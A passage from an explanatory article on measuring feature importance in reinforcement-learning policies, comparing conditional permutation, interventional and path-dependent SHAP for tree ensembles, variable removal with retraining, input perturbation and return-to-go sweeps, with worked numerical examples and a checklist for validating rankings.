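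*Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) describes an alternative in which the researcher predicts the variable from the other inputs, then adds the prediction error from a randomly chosen row. This gives plausible values if the errors do not depend on the other inputs, which is true for jointly normal variables but not in general.

Conditional permutation also changes what the importance score measures. Suppose angle and velocity are jointly normal with variance 1 and correlation 0.95. Among rows with the same velocity, the variance of the angle is only 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. For the policy 2 × angle + velocity, angle's importance therefore falls from 8 to 0.78 and velocity's from 2 to 0.195. Both features look almost irrelevant, although the policy uses nothing else. If they were exact copies of each other, both scores would be zero.

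The 2025 study of accumulated local effects explains that conditional permutation estimates the same quantity as dropping the variable, refitting the model and measuring the loss of accuracy. Conditional permutation is therefore a good test of whether a variable adds information, but a poor test of whether a policy uses it. *Marginal and Conditional Importance Measures from Machine Learning Models* (2025) derives the relationship between the two measures for linear and additive models, which lets researchers convert one into the other. In the example above, dividing the conditional scores by 0.0975 gives back 8 and 2.

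In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) propose three ways to reduce or eliminate predictions outside the range of the data. Two replace a variable's values with ones that fit the other inputs. The third is a restricted form of accumulated local effects, which moves a variable across narrow intervals, using only the rows already in each interval, and adds up the changes in prediction. Hooker and colleagues conclude that a trustworthy score needs at least one more model, so it takes more computation than simple shuffling.

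### Two kinds of SHAP value for trees

Beechey and colleagues explain Shapley values with the example of a parliament of 100 members, in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can pass a law together, and no party can pass one alone, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3 despite the difference in seats.

A SHAP calculation treats the inputs as the parties and the model's output as the vote. It requires an estimate of what the model would output with only some of the inputs. A tree ensemble normally needs all of them, so the software needs some way to replace the hidden ones.

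Interventional SHAP fills in the hidden inputs with values from each row of a background dataset and averages the resulting outputs. Path-dependent SHAP instead follows both branches at a split on a hidden input and weights each by the share of training rows that went that way, using counts stored in the trees.

The following log shows how much this choice can matter. Angle and velocity are both high in 45 rows and both low in 45. Angle alone is high in 5 rows, and velocity alone is high in the remaining 5. The agent pushes right (1) if both are high and left (0) otherwise. A tree tests angle first, then tests velocity if angle is high.

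The average output is 0.45. In a state where both inputs are high, the output is 1, so there is 0.55 to divide between them. If only the angle is known, interventional SHAP takes velocity from all 100 rows, half of which have a high velocity, and gets 0.5. Path-dependent SHAP follows the high-angle branch, where velocity is high in 45 of 50 rows, and gets 0.9. If only the velocity is known, both methods get 0.5. Averaging over the two orders gives these results:

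| Method | Angle | Velocity | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | 0.275 | 0.275 | 50:50 |
| Path-dependent SHAP | 0.475 | 0.075 | 86:14 |
| Impurity importance, over the whole log | 0.405 | 0.090 | 82:18 |

The agent's rule treats angle and velocity alike, but only interventional SHAP gives them equal credit. A tree that tested velocity first would make the same predictions, but path-dependent SHAP and impurity importance would then favour velocity. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) explains that interventional values depend only on the function from inputs to outputs, whereas path-dependent values depend on the particular trees used to compute it.

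If the inputs are independent, the two methods estimate the same values. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) traces the difference to the branch weights, which implicitly assume that each splitting variable is independent of the others. In a simulation in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024), path-dependent SHAP missed the interventional values even though the two inputs were only mildly correlated, at 0.3. The paper describes path-dependent SHAP as inconsistent, meaning that more data would not remove the error.

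Inconsistency in this statistical sense differs from the fault in the fever-and-cough example, where a variable's gain fell as the model relied on it more. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), SHAP for trees avoids that fault. But the guarantee applies to the outputs computed with some inputs hidden, and in path-dependent SHAP those outputs can change when the trees change, even if the policy stays the same.

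Interventional SHAP can create unrealistic states by combining a high angle with a velocity that never occurs alongside it, and it takes longer than path-dependent SHAP. The time path-dependent SHAP needs for one state grows with T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree and D their depth. For 100 trees of depth 11 with 2,048 leaves each, this product is about 25 million. *Beyond TreeSHAP* (2024) notes that a straightforward interventional version multiplies the time by the number of background rows, although faster versions exist.

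A chart's label should include the type of SHAP value. In the standard software, the "feature_perturbation" setting controls the type, and its default in 2023 was "interventional".

### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Researchers must also choose which output to explain. Beechey and colleagues define separate Shapley values for behaviour, outcomes and predictions, each with its own set of axioms.

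A feature's importance can differ between an agent's action and its estimate of future reward, even when one ensemble produces both, as in the boosted policies of Fuhrer and colleagues. Suppose such a policy controls a cart and ignores the cart's position when choosing a push, but its reward estimate falls as the cart nears the end of the track. Position then has a SHAP value of zero for the push and a large one for the estimate. If the estimate is inaccurate, neither value explains the reward the agent actually collects.

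### The red box experiment

Fuhrer and colleagues combined SHAP with a direct test of what their agents had learned. The agent moves around a grid with red, green and blue balls, and a mission text specifies which one to pick up. The grid may also contain a red box, either next to the target or next to another ball. An agent that has learned to head for the box will do well when the box is next to the target and badly when it isn't.

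The boosted-tree agents earned more reward than neural networks in every arrangement tested, including some that differed from those in training. Fuhrer and colleagues then computed SHAP values for the last action of one successful run, in which the box was next to the red target ball. For the tree policy, the target had the largest positive value, followed by the mission text, and the box had little effect. For the neural network, the mission text had a negative value and the cells around the target had a large influence.

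Fuhrer and colleagues conclude that the neural network relied on spurious correlations. The trials aggregate results over five training seeds, so they are good evidence that the trees perform better than the network when the box moves. The SHAP chart is weaker evidence of the reason, because it covers one action in one run that both models completed. The encoding may also explain part of the difference, since the trees received each grid cell as a single category, while the network received the grid as a long list of zeros and ones.

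A gain ranking would be harder to interpret for this kind of policy. Fuhrer and colleagues keep every tree and add new ones as the agent learns. Summed gain would therefore mix the features the current policy uses with those earlier policies used, although they did not test this.

Suppose an early tree raises the score for pushing right by 1 if the cart is right of the centre and lowers it by 1 otherwise, and a later tree does the opposite. Position then no longer affects the push, but the gains from both trees still count towards its importance. Interventional SHAP would correctly give position a value of zero, because it uses the policy's final output.

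Path-dependent SHAP might give position a nonzero value even though it has no effect, because the agent's data changed between the two trees. Suppose the cart was on the right in half of the early tree's training rows and 80% of the later tree's. For a cart on the right, the early tree outputs 1 and its average output is 0, so it contributes 1 − 0 = 1. The later tree outputs −1 and its average output is −0.6, so it contributes −1 + 0.6 = −0.4. Position therefore gets a total value of 0.6.

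### Removing variables and retraining

Researchers can also remove a variable and retrain either the surrogate or the agent. Refitting the surrogate tests whether the remaining inputs can predict the agent's actions, while retraining the agent tests whether a new agent can do the task without the variable. Neither test directly shows which variables the original agent used.

*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) defines three quantities that help explain why. Let v(S) be the reduction in error when the best possible model uses the variables in S instead of predicting a constant. For variable j, the definitions are:

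- Marginal importance is v({j}), the reduction from using j alone.
- Conditional importance is v(all variables) − v(all except j), the loss from removing j.
- Shapley importance is the average reduction from adding j, over all the orders in which the variables could be added.

Suppose a log records an angle in both degrees and radians, and knowing the angle reduces the error by 4. The degrees column then has a marginal importance of 4, a Shapley importance of 2 and a conditional importance of 0. Even if an agent reads that column at every step, a new agent could do just as well without it.

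A variable can also turn out to be unnecessary because the task allows a different strategy. Stieger (2025), in *Rule Extraction and Feature Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, found a possible example in CartPole. Stieger trained neural networks with two learning algorithms, DQN and PPO, and ranked their inputs by impurity importance in a decision tree fitted to the agents' actions and, separately, by gradients, which measure how strongly the network's output responds to small changes in an input.

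The tree ranked the cart's position last, while the gradients ranked it first. Stieger then trained new agents with the same settings and seeds, leaving out either the input the tree had ranked last or the one the gradients had. Agents without the cart's position did slightly better than agents with all four inputs, though the difference was within the margin of error. Without the pole's angle, which the gradients had ranked last, the DQN agents failed to learn the task but the PPO agents almost always solved it.

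This doesn't prove that the gradients were wrong about the original agents. As Stieger suggests, those agents may have learned to stay near the centre of the track, which requires the cart's position. The new agents evidently learned to balance the pole without it. The angle result also shows that the learning algorithm can affect whether a variable is dispensable.

In Lunar Lander, the gradient ranking was the better guide to which inputs to remove. Removing the two leg contacts, which were last in that ranking, gave the best results among the reduced agents. Removing the tree's two lowest-ranked inputs, one leg contact and the horizontal position, cut the combined success rate to about 0.4, on a scale where 2 means that both types of agent solved every episode. Across the two tasks, agents solved 45.4% of episodes when Stieger removed inputs using the tree ranking, 58.2% with the gradient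 ranking and 67.8% with the two combined.

One comparison suggests that retraining can be noisy. When Stieger removed four inputs (both leg contacts, the horizontal position and the angular velocity), the PPO agents still solved 70% of episodes, for a combined score of about 0.7. Agents missing only two of those inputs scored 0.4. Losing information shouldn't make the task easier, so the difference probably comes from chance variation in training. A single retrained agent is therefore weak evidence, and training several for each removal multiplies the computation needed.

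### The heating controller with nine sensors

Stieger also studied a neural network that uses 37 inputs to control heating and ventilation in a simulated office building, to find out which sensors the building could do without. Carbon dioxide readings came first in both the gradient-based and decision-tree rankings, probably because they indicate whether people are in the room. But the rankings disagreed about which room mattered. The carbon dioxide level in zone 2 ranked first by gradients but was missing from the trees' top ten, perhaps because readings from other zones carried much of the same information.

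Stieger kept the nine most important inputs, a reduction of over 70%, and replaced the rest with their long-term averages. The network then chose the same control strategy as before 97% of the time. Its temperature settings differed from the originals by an average of 0.75°C, and its humidity settings by 3.43 percentage points.

Stieger had no access to the building simulation and could not retrain this controller. The test used recorded states, so it shows only that the network's actions change little when 28 inputs are held constant, not how the building would perform with the altered network in control. Small differences in those actions could add up over a day. The 97% is also hard to judge without knowing how often the most common strategy occurs, because always choosing that strategy might score well.

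A retrained controller might need even fewer sensors, or it might use some that the old network ignored. Before removing any hardware, an engineer would want to run the reduced controller in a simulator and measure comfort and energy use.

### Changing an input in the running agent

The most direct test is to change one of the agent's inputs and record what happens. To measure the effect on actions, a researcher shows the policy a state with one altered input and compares its action with the original one. This takes one extra policy call per state. To measure the effect on success, the researcher alters the input throughout an episode and compares the total reward. With 11 inputs, three kinds of change and 50 episodes for each combination, this requires 1,650 episodes, plus some unaltered ones for comparison. Running that many is often practical in a simulator but rarely on a real robot.

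In CartPole, the number of changed pushes is a poor guide to the lost reward, because a wrong push may be harmless or may end the episode.

How the input is changed also matters. Adding a fixed offset imitates a badly calibrated sensor, and holding the reading constant imitates a stuck one. Using readings from another episode keeps each value realistic but can create combinations of inputs that would never occur. Very small changes are unsuitable for trees, because a tree's output stays the same until an input crosses a threshold.

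Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested explanations based on changing one input at a time in Atari games. They worked out which action each part of the screen favoured, combined these results with priority given to objects the agent could soon reach, and checked whether this reproduced the agent's action. Methods that altered inputs reproduced the actions better than methods based on gradients. Chen and colleagues also warn that random changes can produce states that are invalid in the game, so the agent's reactions to them may reveal little about how it normally plays.

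Fuhrer and colleagues added random noise to the inputs of trained agents in simple control tasks. The boosted-tree policies lost much less reward than the neural networks. But the noise was proportional to each input's current size, so a pole angle near zero received hardly any. The noise was also added to all the inputs at once, which tests a policy's overall robustness but cannot show which input it depends on.

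### Return-to-go sweeps

The return-to-go is unusually easy to test because the user sets it. Changing it doesn't require simulating a faulty sensor or a physically impossible state. Polenciuc (2025) trained policies for Hopper using Koirala and Fleming's return-conditioned approach, then ran them with different target returns (*Decision Trees vs. Ensembles in Regression-Based Offline RL*).

The most detailed results are for a single decision tree with a maximum depth of 30, trained on a mixture of medium and expert runs. Polenciuc used five random seeds and ten episodes per seed. Targets and rewards both use a scale based on reference scores, so a target of 1.00 corresponds to a reward of 100. The last column averages the published figures for all five seeds.

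| Target | Seeds 0 and 1 (each) | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 13.6 | 33.2 | 97.8 | 58.6 | 43.3 |
| 0.90 | 73.7 | 60.4 | 88.9 | 113.5 | 82.0 |
| 0.95 | 79.2 | 89.3 | 31.0 | 101.6 | 76.0 |
| 1.00 | 110.3 | 60.6 | 27.5 | 79.1 | 77.6 |

With seed 4, lowering the return-to-go target from 0.90 to 0.85 nearly halved the reward. With seed 3, raising it from 0.85 to 1.00 cut the reward from 97.8 to 27.5. The return-to-go clearly affects how well this policy performs, but raising the target does not reliably raise the reward, as the name might lead readers to expect.

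The choice of target also affects comparisons between policies, because Polenciuc's main scores use the best target for each seed. Choosing the best of just the four targets in the table for each seed gives an average of 104, whereas no single target averages more than 82. Seeds 0 and 1 have identical results, so there are effectively fewer than five independent runs.

These figures do not come from a tree ensemble. Polenciuc also tested XGBoost, which had sharp peaks at certain targets too, but in a more regular pattern. The sweeps measured only reward, so they can't show whether a new target changed most of the robot's actions or only a few early ones that eventually made it fall. Recording the actions in a fixed set of states while varying the target would help show which happened.

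### A procedure for checking a ranking

Someone who has a log and can run the agent could proceed as follows:

1. **Name the importance type.** Give the software version and settings as well, and state whether the ensemble is the policy or a surrogate. For a surrogate, report its fidelity on held-out episodes.
2. **Group related variables.** Put the sine and cosine of an angle in one group, along with any copies in other units. Add up the total gain within each group, and shuffle a group's columns together when computing permutation importance.
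3. **Add a random column.** Preferably, add one for each variable by giving every episode that variable's readings from another episode. The copy then changes as smoothly as the original but should have little connection with the agent's actions. If a variable doesn't clearly score higher than its copy, treat its importance as unproven.
4. **Refit many times.** Fit the ensemble perhaps 100 times to resampled episodes, changing the seed and the order of the columns each time. To draw conclusions about a training method rather than one agent, retrain the agent several times as well.
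5. **Report rank intervals.** For each variable or group, give the range of ranks that covers the middle 90 of 100 refits. An interval of 1 to 2 supports a claim that a variable is near the top, while an interval of 2 to 9 doesn't.
6. **Intervene on the leading variables.** Change them in the agent itself, not only in the surrogate, and measure the effect on both actions and reward. Use the same starting states with and without the change. Include a few low-ranked variables, since the ranking may have missed something.

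If the ensemble is the policy in use, adding columns and refitting creates new policies. Steps 3 to 5 then measure how repeatable the ranking is, but only tests on the original ensemble show what the original policy does. If only a log is available, step 6 is impossible. Permutation importance on held-out episodes can still check the surrogate, but it doesn't test how each variable affects the agent.
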